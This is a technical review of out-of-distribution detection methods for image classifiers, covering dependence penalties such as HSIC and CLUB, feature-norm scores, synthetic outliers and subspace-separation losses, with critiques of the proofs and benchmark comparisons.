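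The proof in Lin and colleagues' appendix contains an error that hides the problem. In computing the squared norm, they square the contribution of each inlier and then add, when the contributions should be added first and then squared. Their expression equals

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{m,n} (z_{mj}\,q_n)^2 = \|q\|^2 \sum_j \|z_j\|^2$$

where $z_{mj}$ is component $m$ of inlier $j$'s feature. This, too, depends on $q$ only through its length. They go on to argue that if it is zero, $Q$ must be zero as well. That's true, but the expression is zero only when $q$ is zero or every inlier feature is, so the conclusion covers no case of interest.

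The inner product is still a lower bound on the matrix norm divided by $N$, because a cosine never exceeds 1 and so $|\mu^\top q|$ is at most $\|\mu\|\,\|q\|$. This bound holds for any vectors. Both quantities also grow with $\|q\|$, so it is unsurprising that they rise together. Lin and colleagues plotted the two quantities for real test inputs, found that one behaved like a lower bound on the other and rose with it, and took this as support for the score, but the plot would probably look similar for a network trained without HSIC.

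$Q$ can still be a sensible detector, because it measures how similar an input's feature is to a class mean. The justification for using it should be based on that similarity.

### The score printed for Conditional-i

Wang and colleagues follow the same route but keep the matrix norm:

$$t = \max_c \frac{1}{N}\left\|Z^{(c)\top} S\right\|_F$$

$S$ is an $N \times d$ matrix whose rows all equal $q$, and $Z^{(c)}$ holds the features of class $c$. The paper defines $Z^{(c)}$ as $d \times N$, so its transpose is $N \times d$, and the product is undefined unless $N = d$. There are two natural ways to fix this, and they give different detectors.

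If $Z^{(c)}$ should have been $N \times d$, as in the HSIC identity that the score comes from, the calculation above applies and $t = \|q\| \max_c \|\mu_c\|$. The class with the longest mean gives the maximum for every input, so the score is proportional to feature length.

If instead $S$ should have been transposed, the product is an $N \times N$ matrix containing the inner products of $q$ with the individual inliers, each repeated $N$ times. The score becomes a root mean square:

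$$t = \max_c \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(z_i^{(c)\top} q\big)^2}$$

This is close to HOOD's score. Its square equals $(\mu_c^\top q)^2$ plus the variance of the inner products within the class, so the two coincide when all the features of a class are identical.

The table compares the scores for the two classes used earlier. The root mean square calculation uses assumed features of (5, 1) and (3, 1) for one class and (1, 2) and (1, 4) for the other, which give the same means as before.

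| Test feature | HOOD's score | Length only | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 13 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| (1, 3) | 10 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| (3, 3) | 15 | 17.5 | 15.3 |

Wang and colleagues describe the score as a search for the class on which the test feature depends most. That description fits the root mean square version better, but the formula's derivation fits the length-only version better. Their theorem assumes that every feature has length 1, which would make the length-only score the same for every input and therefore unable to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Training doesn't impose that length, so either version could have produced the reported results.

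### Feature length as a detection score

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* why a detector that looks only at a feature's length can work. When each weight in the final layer is replaced with its sign, +1 or −1, and the predicted class has +1 exactly where the feature has active (positive) components, that class's logit is the sum of the components. For a feature of (3, 1, 0) and signs (+, +, −), the logit is 4. This is also the feature's $\ell_1$ length, the sum of its components' absolute values. Length is then the confidence of a hidden, simplified classifier, and it should be lower on outliers for the same reasons as ordinary confidence.

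Their experiments show how unreliable it can be. The FPR95 figures here count inliers as positive, so they give the share of outliers accepted.

| Inliers | Softmax | Energy | Feature length | Length per active component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.2% | 47.2% | 43.0% | 30.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | 50.1% | 39.6% | 95.2% | 31.6% |

On CIFAR-10, feature length beats both standard scores. On ImageNet-1K, it is no better than guessing by this metric until Park and colleagues divide it by the number of active components. The ImageNet network learned its features with a contrastive loss, which typically compares only their directions, so training may not have made their lengths informative.

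Papers disagree about whether networks generally produce shorter features for unfamiliar images. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) attributes the shorter features to cross-entropy, which lengthens features during training, but warns that unrecognisable images can also activate a network strongly. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that well-trained models consistently show larger activations on inliers. Müller and Hein argue in *Mahalanobis++* (2025) that the pattern doesn't hold generally. In many of the 44 ImageNet models they studied, feature length varied strongly both between and within classes.

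Müller and Hein's remedy is to scale every feature to length 1, which discards length. They apply this to the Mahalanobis score, which measures the distance from a feature to the nearest class mean relative to how much features usually vary in each direction. Scaling improved detection in 41 of the 44 models and cut the average share of outliers accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%. This result doesn't carry over directly to HOOD's score. In the model they examine most closely, the unscaled Mahalanobis score wrongly accepts outliers because their features are short, and an inner product would tend to flag those outliers. The result is still a reason to check whether length helps on a given network before relying on it.

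### How much of the gain comes from the score

Lin and colleagues tested three CIFAR-100 networks with both scores. Outliers are the positive class from here on, so FPR95 is the share of inliers wrongly flagged as outliers.

| Training | Test score | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Softmax | 65.84% | 74.76% | 33.25% |
| Ordinary classifier | Inner product | 80.03% | 65.03% | 25.74% |
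| Outlier exposure | Softmax | 47.61% | 86.82% | 58.48% |
| Outlier exposure | Inner product | 40.72% | 86.81% | 57.67% |
| HOOD | Softmax | 45.05% | 87.91% | 63.65% |
| HOOD | Inner product | 34.44% | 88.37% | 67.90% |

HOOD's training cuts FPR95 by about 21 points compared with an ordinary classifier when both use the softmax score. Using the inner product without training outliers makes all three metrics much worse.

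HOOD's headline FPR95 is 34.44%, against 47.61% for outlier exposure, but this 13.2-point advantage reflects changes to both the training and the score. When both methods use softmax, the advantage is 2.6 points, and when both use the inner product, it is 6.3. The training therefore explains at most half of the headline gap in FPR95. Its advantage is larger on AUPR, at 5.2 points with softmax and 10.2 with the inner product.

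Even the 6.3 points don't measure the effect of the penalty alone, because the HOOD network in this table trained on strongly distorted outliers and the outlier exposure network didn't. Without the distortions, HOOD with its own score has a worse FPR95 than outlier exposure with the same score (43.81% against 40.72%). HOOD stays slightly ahead on AUROC (87.93% against 86.81%) and AUPR (59.90% against 57.67%). Lin and colleagues found that distortions hurt outlier exposure under softmax, but they report no result for that network with the inner product.

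For outlier exposure, changing the score lowers FPR95 by seven points but barely changes AUROC and AUPR. The inner product evidently helps a detector catch the last few outliers it needs to reach 95%, without ranking inputs better overall, so a comparison based on FPR95 alone would overstate its value.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test of Conditional-i on ImageNet-1K. The rows for outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning come from their main comparison, which uses each method's usual score.

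| Training | Test score | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Softmax | 66.05% | 72.98% | 32.93% |
| Ordinary classifier | Conditional-i's | 70.69% | 69.31% | 37.48% |
| Outlier exposure | Softmax | 57.32% | 81.47% | 45.37% |
| Energy fine-tuning | Energy | 48.90% | 84.56% | 46.66% |
| Conditional-i | Softmax | 56.76% | 81.20% | 48.37% |
| Conditional-i | Conditional-i's | 42.84% | 86.79% | 55.00% |

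With softmax, Conditional-i and outlier exposure perform about equally on FPR95 and AUROC, since the differences are smaller than outlier exposure's reported variation between runs. Using Conditional-i's own score lowers its FPR95 by another 14 points. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the training and the score should be used together. It could equally mean that outlier exposure would also gain from the new score, as it did on CIFAR-100, but they don't report that combination here.

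Outlier exposure has an advantage under the softmax score, because its loss directly trains the probabilities that the score uses. HOOD and Conditional-i match it there even though they don't specify an output for outliers. Energy fine-tuning is a better comparison for Conditional-i's full method, because both scores keep the overall level of the logits. Conditional-i still does better, by six points of FPR95 and eight of AUPR.

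It is less clear why the inner product works only after training on outliers. An ordinary loss is computed without outliers, so it doesn't directly influence the length of their features. Outlier exposure does, because it trains the network to give outliers nearly even probabilities, and short features produce these by making the logits small. HSIC is harder to explain, because shifting all the outlier features by the same amount leaves it unchanged but can greatly change their scores. With the class means from earlier, a tight cluster around (0.2, 0.2) scores about 1, and an equally tight one around (6, 6) scores about 30. HOOD's results suggest that its outliers gather where inner products are low.

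One guess is that the easiest way to give thousands of unlike images the same feature is to leave most of its components inactive for all of them, which also makes the feature short. The weight decay in HOOD's training would also shorten features by favouring small weights. Measuring the average length of outlier features with and without the penalty would test this. If the outliers gathered away from zero instead, distance from the mean of the training outliers might be a better score than the one either method uses.

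The missing combinations would also take little compute to test, because a new test score requires no retraining. An experiment could apply the softmax, energy, feature-length and inner-product scores to the same set of trained networks, with the same distortions for every method that uses outliers. Comparing the training methods, each with its best score, would show how much the dependence penalty adds.

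## Real and fabricated training outliers

Neither HOOD nor Conditional-i specifies what feature an outlier should have, so what the network learns about outliers depends heavily on which ones it is trained on. Researchers have varied the number of training outliers and how closely they resemble the inliers. They have also replaced real outliers with distorted inliers or with points generated directly in feature space.

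### Outliers of middling difficulty

Lin and colleagues tested whether HOOD learns more from outliers that are easy or hard to tell from inliers. They trained an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier without outliers, used it to compute the top softmax probability of every image in the outlier collection, and ranked the images from highest to lowest. They then split the ranking into eight equal groups and trained on each group separately. Group 1 has the highest probabilities, so its images are the hardest to tell from inliers, and group 8 has the lowest.

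HOOD detected outliers best after training on group 5 or 6, and did worse toward both ends of the ranking. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because easy outliers are already independent of the inliers, so HSIC has no dependence to remove, while the hardest ones share so much meaning with the inliers that HSIC can fail.

With random pairing, though, the true dependence is zero in all eight groups. Contraction could also explain the curve. If an ordinary classifier already gives easy outliers similar features, their spread is small and the penalty has little effect. The hardest outliers probably vary along the directions that separate the inlier classes, so drawing them together would raise the cross-entropy loss. Measuring the spread of each group's features before and after training would test this explanation.

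Mislabelled images are another possible reason for the poor results with group 1. Lin and colleagues removed the parts of the outlier collection that overlap with CIFAR, but any picture of a bus they missed would probably get a high softmax probability and end up in group 1. The network would then train on buses as both inliers and outliers.

### How many outliers are enough

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues drew random pools of 1,000 to 10 million outliers from the full collection. HOOD did slightly better with more outliers, but its performance didn't fall much until the pool was smaller than 10,000.

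CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, and HOOD uses two outliers per inlier in each of 100 epochs, so a full run draws 10 million outliers. Training therefore uses each outlier about once with a pool of 10 million and about 1,000 times with a pool of 10,000. The smaller pool works nearly as well, which suggests that variety matters more than quantity, since even 10,000 random web images cover many kinds of object. With a pool of only 1,000, the network may be able to memorise the images and give them all a similar feature without learning anything that applies to new ones.

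The threshold probably differs between tasks and methods. On Shah's leaf photographs, outlier exposure worked well with only 1,600 training outliers.

### Turning inliers into outliers

When no real outliers are available, both HOOD and Conditional-i can train on distorted inliers. Lin and colleagues use RandAugment, which applies $N$ randomly chosen image operations, such as rotating, shearing or changing the colours, one after another with strength $M$. They set $N = 5$ and $M = 30$. Wang and colleagues combine RandAugment with CutMix, which cuts a rectangle out of one image and pastes it over part of another.

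Image rotation and mixing were both invented to give classifiers more varied training data. In that use, a rotated bus keeps the label "bus", and an image that is 70% bus and 30% willow tree gets a label split in the same proportions. When they are used to create outliers, the network should treat the resulting images as belonging to no class.

However, both papers define inliers by class, so a bus with strange colours is still an inlier. A network trained this way may learn to reject inliers photographed in poor conditions. The test inliers are ordinary photographs, so the experiments can't show whether this happens.

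Distortion can also leave artifacts that are easy to spot, such as the blank corners of a rotated image or the straight edges of a pasted rectangle. The network might learn to detect only these artifacts, as happened with the noisy images that Hendrycks and colleagues used.

One advantage of fabricated outliers for research is that each comes from a known inlier. Matching every image with its distorted copy would provide the related pairs needed to test whether removing dependence helps detection.

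### Results with fabricated outliers

The table reports FPR95 with outliers as the positive class, which is the share of inliers wrongly flagged as outliers. For each experiment, the third column gives the result of the best method trained without any outliers, real or fabricated.

| Experiment | Inliers | No outliers | Outlier exposure | HOOD | Conditional-i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 56.52% | 58.69% | 47.38% | – |
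| Lin and colleagues | Places365 | 66.20% | 79.91% | 62.66% | – |
| Lin and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 45.01% | 19.19% | 1.70% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 53.77% | 53.29% | 54.91% | 51.09% |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | 52.18% | 63.43% | 52.28% | 50.20% |

In the first three rows, HOOD clearly beats outlier exposure trained on the same fabricated images. On Places365 and Tiny-ImageNet, it also has a lower FPR95 than outlier exposure with real outliers (78.91% and 7.77%). Part of the advantage may come from HOOD's inner-product score, which also lowered the FPR95 of outlier exposure with real outliers.

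Wang and colleagues find the reverse order on CIFAR-100, with outlier exposure 1.6 points ahead of HOOD on FPR95. Outlier exposure also has a slightly higher AUROC (83.44% against 83.12%), though HOOD still leads on AUPR (55.18% against 51.25%). HOOD's FPR95 is 7.5 points worse than in the earlier paper, and outlier exposure's is 5.4 points better.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Wang and colleagues added CutMix and used a much wider network, with 640-dimensional features instead of 128-dimensional ones. Yet both papers report three identical figures for the ordinary softmax classifier on CIFAR-100, which is very unlikely for two different networks. The later paper may have reused the earlier results, in which case its comparison with that baseline mixes two architectures.

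On FPR95, HOOD does no better than the best outlier-free method in the last two rows. That method is the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-100 and ODIN on ImageNet-1K. ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature and slightly alters the input before computing the softmax. Conditional-i beats both by two to three points. But its AUPR on ImageNet-1K is nearly the same as ODIN's (44.55% against 44.53%), so the benefit of training on fabricated outliers there is small.

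Real outliers still work much better. Replacing them with fabricated ones raises Conditional-i's FPR95 from 32.66% to 51.09% on CIFAR-100 and from 42.84% to 50.20% on ImageNet-1K.

Wang and colleagues also tested the two distortions separately on ImageNet-1K:

| Training | FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 66.05% | 72.98% | 32.93% |
| Conditional-i, CutMix only | 61.45% | 75.77% | 42.17% |
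| Conditional-i, RandAugment only | 56.15% | 79.31% | 42.47% |
| Conditional-i, both | 50.20% | 81.20% | 44.55% |

Only the last three rows isolate the effect of the distortions. The ordinary classifier in the first row was trained without outliers or a dependence penalty and uses a different test score, so the drop from 66.05% to 50.20% reflects all three differences.

Wang and colleagues write that the other distortions also help Conditional-i surpass existing methods, but in their own results, Conditional-i does worse than ODIN on all three metrics when it uses either distortion alone. The combination may work better because the two distortions leave different traces, so no single kind of trace identifies every fabricated outlier.

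### Outliers made in feature space

Some methods generate outlier features instead of images. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), an influential early example from 2022, fits a Gaussian to the features of each inlier class and samples from its low-probability region. This takes far less computation than generating images and needs no outside data.

More recent work gives further reasons to avoid real outliers. *BootOOD* (2025), which builds its outliers from inlier features, argues that even a carefully chosen outlier collection may not match the fine distinctions needed to detect near outliers. Fitting a wide variety of outliers can also lower the classifier's accuracy on inliers. *VMF-GOS* (2026) is for datasets in which some classes have very few examples, and aims to replace collections such as 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators have since withdrawn. It projects the inlier features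 onto a sphere and samples outliers from a low-likelihood ring around them.

These methods use losses other than HSIC, and HOOD's penalty would suit them poorly. The penalty appears to work by changing how the network maps outlier images to features, but a generated feature is not computed from an image. The penalty could therefore act only on the inliers, drawing their features together, which cross-entropy would resist.

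### Where the useful outliers lie

Li and Zhang's HamOS generates outliers between classes. It starts at the midpoint between the mean features of two neighbouring classes and takes random steps that favour points farther from both. It keeps the position reached after each round, so the outliers lie at a range of distances from the classes. It rejects any point whose estimated inlier log-likelihood exceeds the midpoint's by more than a margin $\delta$.

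*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its method, GCOS, starts at the mean of one class and moves in a direction in which that class hardly varies. It stops at a random distance between the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out inliers, with distance measured relative to the usual variation in each direction. This is meant to produce outliers that can be separated from inliers, but not trivially. In a plot of the features, the GCOS outliers gather on the far sides of neighbouring classes, not in the gap between them.

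From here on, inliers are the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted. HamOS reaches an FPR95 of 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and 46.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 42.4% and 58.6% for VOS. Much of this improvement comes from a contrastive loss that makes the inlier classes compact and well separated. With that loss and no training outliers, FPR95 is 16.3% on CIFAR-10 and 49.6% on CIFAR-100.

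Only limited evidence suggests that an intermediate distance is best. On CIFAR-10, HamOS has an FPR95 of 10.5% with a margin of $\delta = 0.1$ and 12.5% with $\delta = 0$ or $\delta = 0.2$, but on CIFAR-100 the margin has no consistent effect. It is also unclear how to interpret these results, because Li and Zhang write that a larger margin rejects more points, but in their formula it rejects fewer.

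Using a range of distances has better support. Going from one round of steps to five lowers FPR95 from 13.8% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.6% to 46.7% on CIFAR-100. More rounds also produce more outliers, which could account for some of the gain. But Karzanov and Detyniecki found no clear trend when they varied the number of outliers per class. They suggest, much as HOOD's pool-size experiment does, that quality and diversity may matter more than quantity.

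GCOS itself has less consistent results than its main comparison suggests. The table gives AUROC on four tasks with near outliers.

| Inliers | Test outliers | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | The same digits in other colours | 94.71% | 99.50% | 92.90% |
| Ten dog breeds | Similar breeds | 99.25% | 99.55% | 97.39% |
| Intact industrial objects | Defective ones | 80.37% | 95.61% | 98.71% |
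| Retinal images graded for diabetic damage | Other eye diseases | 70.52% | 79.23% | 76.60% |

The main results average 93.5%, ahead of the 92.0% for NCIS, which generates outlier images with a diffusion model, but the five-run means average only 91.4%. In two of the tasks, the outliers belong to trained classes, for example a 3 in a new colour or a cracked bottle. These tasks test the distribution-based definition, so good results on them may not carry over to new classes.

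To isolate the effect of location, Karzanov and Detyniecki also trained with the VOS loss but took the outliers from GCOS. AUROC rose from 70.5% to 80.1% on the retinal images, barely changed on the dog breeds, and fell slightly on the coloured digits. Averaged over four test sets, FPR95 rose from 36.0% to 41.6% with CIFAR-10 as inliers and stayed at about 67% with CIFAR-100.

GCOS also did worse than the Gaussian outliers on the standard near-outlier tests. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and CIFAR-100 as outliers, FPR95 was 49.0% for the Gaussian outliers, 56.5% for the GCOS outliers with the same loss, and 72.5% for GCOS with its own loss. With the two datasets swapped, the figures were 80.0%, 83.5% and 89.5%. HamOS beat all its competitors on near outliers for CIFAR-10, but for CIFAR-100 no method was consistently best.

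## Other penalties that separate inlier from outlier features

Several later methods also train on features directly, but without HSIC. One keeps HOOD's goal of making inlier and outlier features independent but measures dependence differently. Others instead give the two groups different directions in feature space.

### An upper bound on mutual information

Lin and colleagues chose HSIC because they considered mutual information too hard to estimate during training. Gao, He and Pu (2024), in *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, instead minimise an upper bound on it called CLUB (contrastive log-ratio upper bound). For an inlier feature $z$ and an outlier feature $g$, the bound is

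$$\hat I(g; z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(g,z)}[\log p(z \mid g)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(g)}\mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[\log p(z \mid g)]$$

The first average is over actual pairs, and the second is over pairs made by drawing $g$ and $z$ separately. If $g$ helps predict $z$, actual pairs have a higher average log-probability and the bound is positive. The bound exceeds the mutual information by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the product $p(g)\,p(z)$ and the joint distribution $p(g,z)$. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the features are independent.

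The bound can be loose. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and partners match 90% of the time. The mutual information is then 0.53 bits and the bound is 1.27 bits. If partners always match, the mutual information is 1 bit but the bound is infinite, because some separately drawn pairs are mismatched and so have probability zero under the joint distribution.

Gao and colleagues generate their outliers before training. They pass the inliers through a large pretrained network, find the ones farthest from their neighbours, and sample new points around them. They use these points as prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The method keeps the generator's internal representation and discards the picture, and 300 of these representations are enough for a training run.

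1. Run a batch of inliers through the classifier and compute the cross-entropy.
2. Add distillation losses, which train the classifier to imitate the outputs and features of the large pretrained network.
3. Use two small networks to project the sampled points and the generator's representations into the classifier's feature space.
4. Compute the bound between the inlier features and each kind of projected outlier.
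5. Add the two bounds, with weights of 0.1 and 0.2, and update the network.

Gao and colleagues don't say how they pair inliers with outliers in step 4. Each outlier is derived from a particular inlier, so pairing it with that inlier, or with others of the same class, would create a real dependence for the penalty to remove. If they draw the two independently, the penalty has the same problem as HOOD's random pairing. In that case $p(z \mid g) = p(z)$, so the two averages are equal for every network and the exact bound has no gradient.

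Estimation error rescued HOOD from this problem, because the bias of the HSIC estimate pulls the outliers together. CLUB may not have a similar effect. The true $p(z \mid g)$ is unknown, so an implementation has to approximate it. If the approximation is a Gaussian with mean $\mu(g)$ and fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the bound simplifies to

$$\hat I(g; z) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(z, \mu(g)\big)$$

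For a fixed function $\mu$, this averages to exactly zero over all possible pairings of a batch. Random pairs would then add noise to training but have no systematic effect, unless $\mu$ overfits the pairs in the batch.

Training can also bring the penalty to zero without changing the classifier if it updates the projection networks. The outliers pass only through those networks, not through the classifier, so the penalty disappears if the networks give every outlier the same output.

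The results fit these doubts. The table gives results on CIFAR-100 with and without the method's parts, using the energy score. Gao and colleagues don't state which group they count as positive for FPR95, so it is safest to compare the figures only with each other.

| Distillation | CLUB penalties | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on inliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 55.83% | 80.85% | 76.22% |
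| No | Both | 55.93% | 80.12% | 75.06% |
| Yes | None | 51.45% | 83.50% | 77.42% |
| Yes | Sampled points only | 48.72% | 84.41% | 77.66% |
| Yes | Both (mean of three runs) | 51.30 ± 4.14% | 83.36 ± 1.43% | 76.89 ± 0.20% |

Distillation alone does as well as the full method, and the penalties alone do no better than ordinary training. Only the best of Gao and colleagues' three runs, with an FPR95 of 47.00%, clearly supports their claim that combining the two significantly improves detection.

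They also tried a score based on the distance from a test feature to its nearest training features. With this score, FPR95 rose from 52.35% with ordinary training to 53.01% with the full method, although a penalty that moved inliers and outliers apart should have lowered it. On CIFAR-10, the full method lowered FPR95 from 23.22% to 17.89% with the energy score, but they don't report how much of this reduction comes from distillation.

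### Neural collapse and the separation loss

*Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loss that determines where the outliers gather, which HOOD does not do. The loss relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. During neural collapse, the features of each class converge until they point in nearly the same direction as that class's weight vector in the final layer.

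After collapse, the inliers occupy few of the available dimensions. A classifier with $C$ classes has $C$ weight vectors, which span at most $C$ dimensions. The image network that Wu and colleagues use for CIFAR has 128-dimensional features, so at least 118 dimensions are spare with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and at least 28 with CIFAR-100. The separation loss pushes outliers into these spare dimensions:

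$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \left| g^\top w_c \right|$$

Here the outlier feature $g$ and the weight vectors $w_c$ are scaled to length 1, so each term is the absolute value of a cosine. Suppose two classes have weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). An outlier at (0.6, 0, 0.8) has a loss of 0.3. Moving it to (0, 0, 1) brings the loss to zero.

Wu and colleagues add this loss to outlier exposure during fine-tuning. For CIFAR, they start from a half-trained classifier and train it for another 50 epochs, adding the new terms halfway through.

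1. Run 128 labelled inliers and 256 outliers through the network.
2. Compute the cross-entropy on the inliers and the outlier-exposure loss on the outliers.
3. Compute the separation loss on the outliers.
4. Compute a clustering loss, which is the negative cosine between each inlier's feature and the weight vector of its class.
5. Add the four terms, with a weight of 0.5 for outlier exposure and 1 for the rest, and update the network.

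No step needs pairs, and an outlier's loss doesn't depend on the other outliers in the batch. HSIC draws the outliers toward each other, but the separation loss lets them spread out anywhere in the spare dimensions. The separation loss therefore confines outliers to a subspace of their own, as Lin and colleagues said HOOD's loss would do.

The separation loss is similar to outlier exposure. Ignoring bias terms, a feature orthogonal to every weight vector has a logit of zero for every class, so its class probabilities are equal. In a fully collapsed network, equal class probabilities also imply that the feature is orthogonal to every weight vector. The weight vectors sum to zero, so the logits do too, and they can only be equal if they are all zero.

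The two losses differ in practice because collapse is incomplete. Outlier exposure can also make the probabilities nearly equal by shortening a feature vector, which leaves its cosines unchanged.

The separation loss improved detection on CIFAR-100. Inliers are the positive class from here on, so FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted.

| Training on outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 37.77% | 92.21% |
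| With the clustering loss | 39.91% | 91.22% |
| With the separation loss | 33.30% | 93.42% |
| With both | 29.47% | 94.00% |

The test score for the full method is the maximum softmax probability plus the average absolute cosine with the weight vectors. Unlike with HOOD, the choice of score matters little, since the full method still reaches an FPR95 of 29.96% with softmax alone. Over five repeated runs, outlier exposure averaged 36.29% and the full method 29.50%, so the gain isn't due to one lucky run.

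The gain depends on the kind of outlier and on the number of spare dimensions. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and CIFAR-100 as near outliers, FPR95 fell only from 25.05% to 24.60%. A narrower network used on CIFAR-100 has 64-dimensional features, so its 100 weight vectors can span the whole feature space, leaving no direction orthogonal to all of them. With this network, FPR95 improved by 2.2 points instead of 8.3, and AUROC hardly changed.

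The same limit may explain why FPR95 on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, improved by 2.9 points with ResNet50 but by only 0.6 points with the vision transformer ViT-B/16. ResNet50's features have 2,048 dimensions, while ViT-B/16's have 768.

Wu and colleagues also tried losses that moved outliers away from the weight vectors by Euclidean distance. FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 43.20%, worse than with outlier exposure alone. Lin and colleagues' MMD baseline also did poorly on that dataset. In both experiments a distance penalty failed to generalize to new outliers, but only Wu and colleagues show an alternative that separates inliers from outliers by direction.

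### Orthogonal features and independent features

Wang and colleagues also describe Conditional-i's outlier features as orthogonal to the inlier features, but they mean that the two don't vary together from one pair to the next. In the separation loss, orthogonality means that each individual outlier's feature is at a right angle to a weight vector.

A two-dimensional example shows that neither property implies the other. Four inliers have the features (1, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 0), and each row of the table gives a different set of partners. HSIC uses a linear kernel.

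| Outlier features, in order | Cosine with any inlier | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 2) | 0 | 1/9 |
| (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 0) | 1 | 1/9 |

In the first row, every outlier feature is orthogonal to every inlier feature, but the features are fully dependent because an outlier feature's length determines the length of the inlier feature paired with it. In the third row, the inlier and outlier features are independent, even though they all point in the same direction.

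A detector can separate the groups perfectly in the first two rows by checking whether the second component is above zero. It can't separate them in the last two rows, because both groups have the same features.

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, outlier features became orthogonal to the weight vectors but not to the inlier features. For unseen test outliers, they report an average cosine of 0.00003 with the weight vector of the predicted class, down from 0.47 in an ordinary classifier. When they replaced the weight vectors with the average feature of each class, the cosine was 0.31, down from 0.81. Inlier features had a cosine of only 0.75 with the weight vector of the predicted class, so the collapse that the method assumes was far from complete.

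### One subspace for each group

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces RecOE, which learns the directions for both groups instead of taking them from the classifier's weights. It learns two matrices, $U_{\text{in}}$ and $U_{\text{out}}$, each with $k$ perpendicular columns of length 1. The columns of $U_{\text{in}}$ span a subspace meant to contain most of the variation among inliers, and those of $U_{\text{out}}$ span one meant to do the same for training outliers.

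The method scales each feature to length 1 and subtracts the mean of the group in question, which gives $\hat z_{\text{in}}$ or $\hat z_{\text{out}}$. The reconstruction error is the part of the result that lies outside a subspace:

$$E_j(x) = \left\|\hat z_j - U_j U_j^\top \hat z_j\right\|^2, \qquad j \in \{\text{in}, \text{out}\}$$

Suppose the inlier subspace is the horizontal axis, the outlier subspace is the vertical axis, and both means are zero. The feature (0.9, 0.2) has an error of 0.04 in the inlier subspace and 0.81 in the outlier subspace. Its detection score, $E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}}$, is 0.77. A high score indicates an inlier. The feature (0.1, 0.8) scores −0.63.

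The loss adds three terms to the cross-entropy and does not include outlier exposure:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} = \sum_{\text{inliers}} E_{\text{in}} + \sum_{\text{outliers}} E_{\text{out}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \sum_{\text{inliers}} \max(0, m - E_{\text{out}}) + \sum_{\text{outliers}} \max(0, m - E_{\text{in}})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \left\|U_{\text{in}}^\top U_{\text{out}}\right\|_F^2$$

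The fit term lowers each group's error in its own subspace. The margin term raises each group's error in the other subspace until it reaches $m$. The overlap term is zero when the subspaces are perpendicular and $k$ when they are identical.

In each training step, the network computes features for a batch of inliers and a batch of outliers, and the method computes both errors for every input. Gradient descent then updates the network, while a separate optimiser updates the two matrices and keeps their columns perpendicular. Training starts with half of the $k$ directions and adds the rest in stages.

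For CIFAR-10, $k$ is 64 and the features have 128 dimensions, so two perpendicular subspaces fill the space. If the group means coincide, the two errors add up to the squared length of $\hat z$, so a feature that fits one subspace well must fit the other badly. On ImageNet-1K, the margin $m$ is 5. The error can never reach this margin, because a feature of length 1 minus a mean of length at most 1 has a squared length of at most 4. The term therefore always pushes the error higher.

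None of the terms uses pairs. Unlike HOOD's average penalty, which depends on how widely the outliers spread, the overlap term depends only on directions. It turns out to contribute little, as removing one term at a time on CIFAR-10 shows:

| Terms in the loss | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.36% | 98.68% |
| Without overlap | 4.77% | 98.40% |
| Without fit | 14.89% | 95.83% |
| Without margin | 29.19% | 94.57% |

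The standard deviation of the full method's FPR95 is 0.76 points, so the 0.4-point difference from the overlap term could be due to chance. The margin term already separates the groups, and the weight on the overlap term is only 0.001.

*Subspace Learning* also compares RecOE directly with the separation loss and VPC, a 2026 penalty that uses reference directions fixed in advance. All the methods in the table train on outliers.

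| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet-1K FPR95 | ImageNet-1K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 13.76% | 97.53% | 61.94% | 81.58% |
| Separation loss | 8.95% | 95.43% | 60.19% | 83.27% |
| VPC | 15.12% | 96.51% | 56.50% | 84.70% |
| RecOE | 4.36% | 98.68% | 36.32% | 91.06% |

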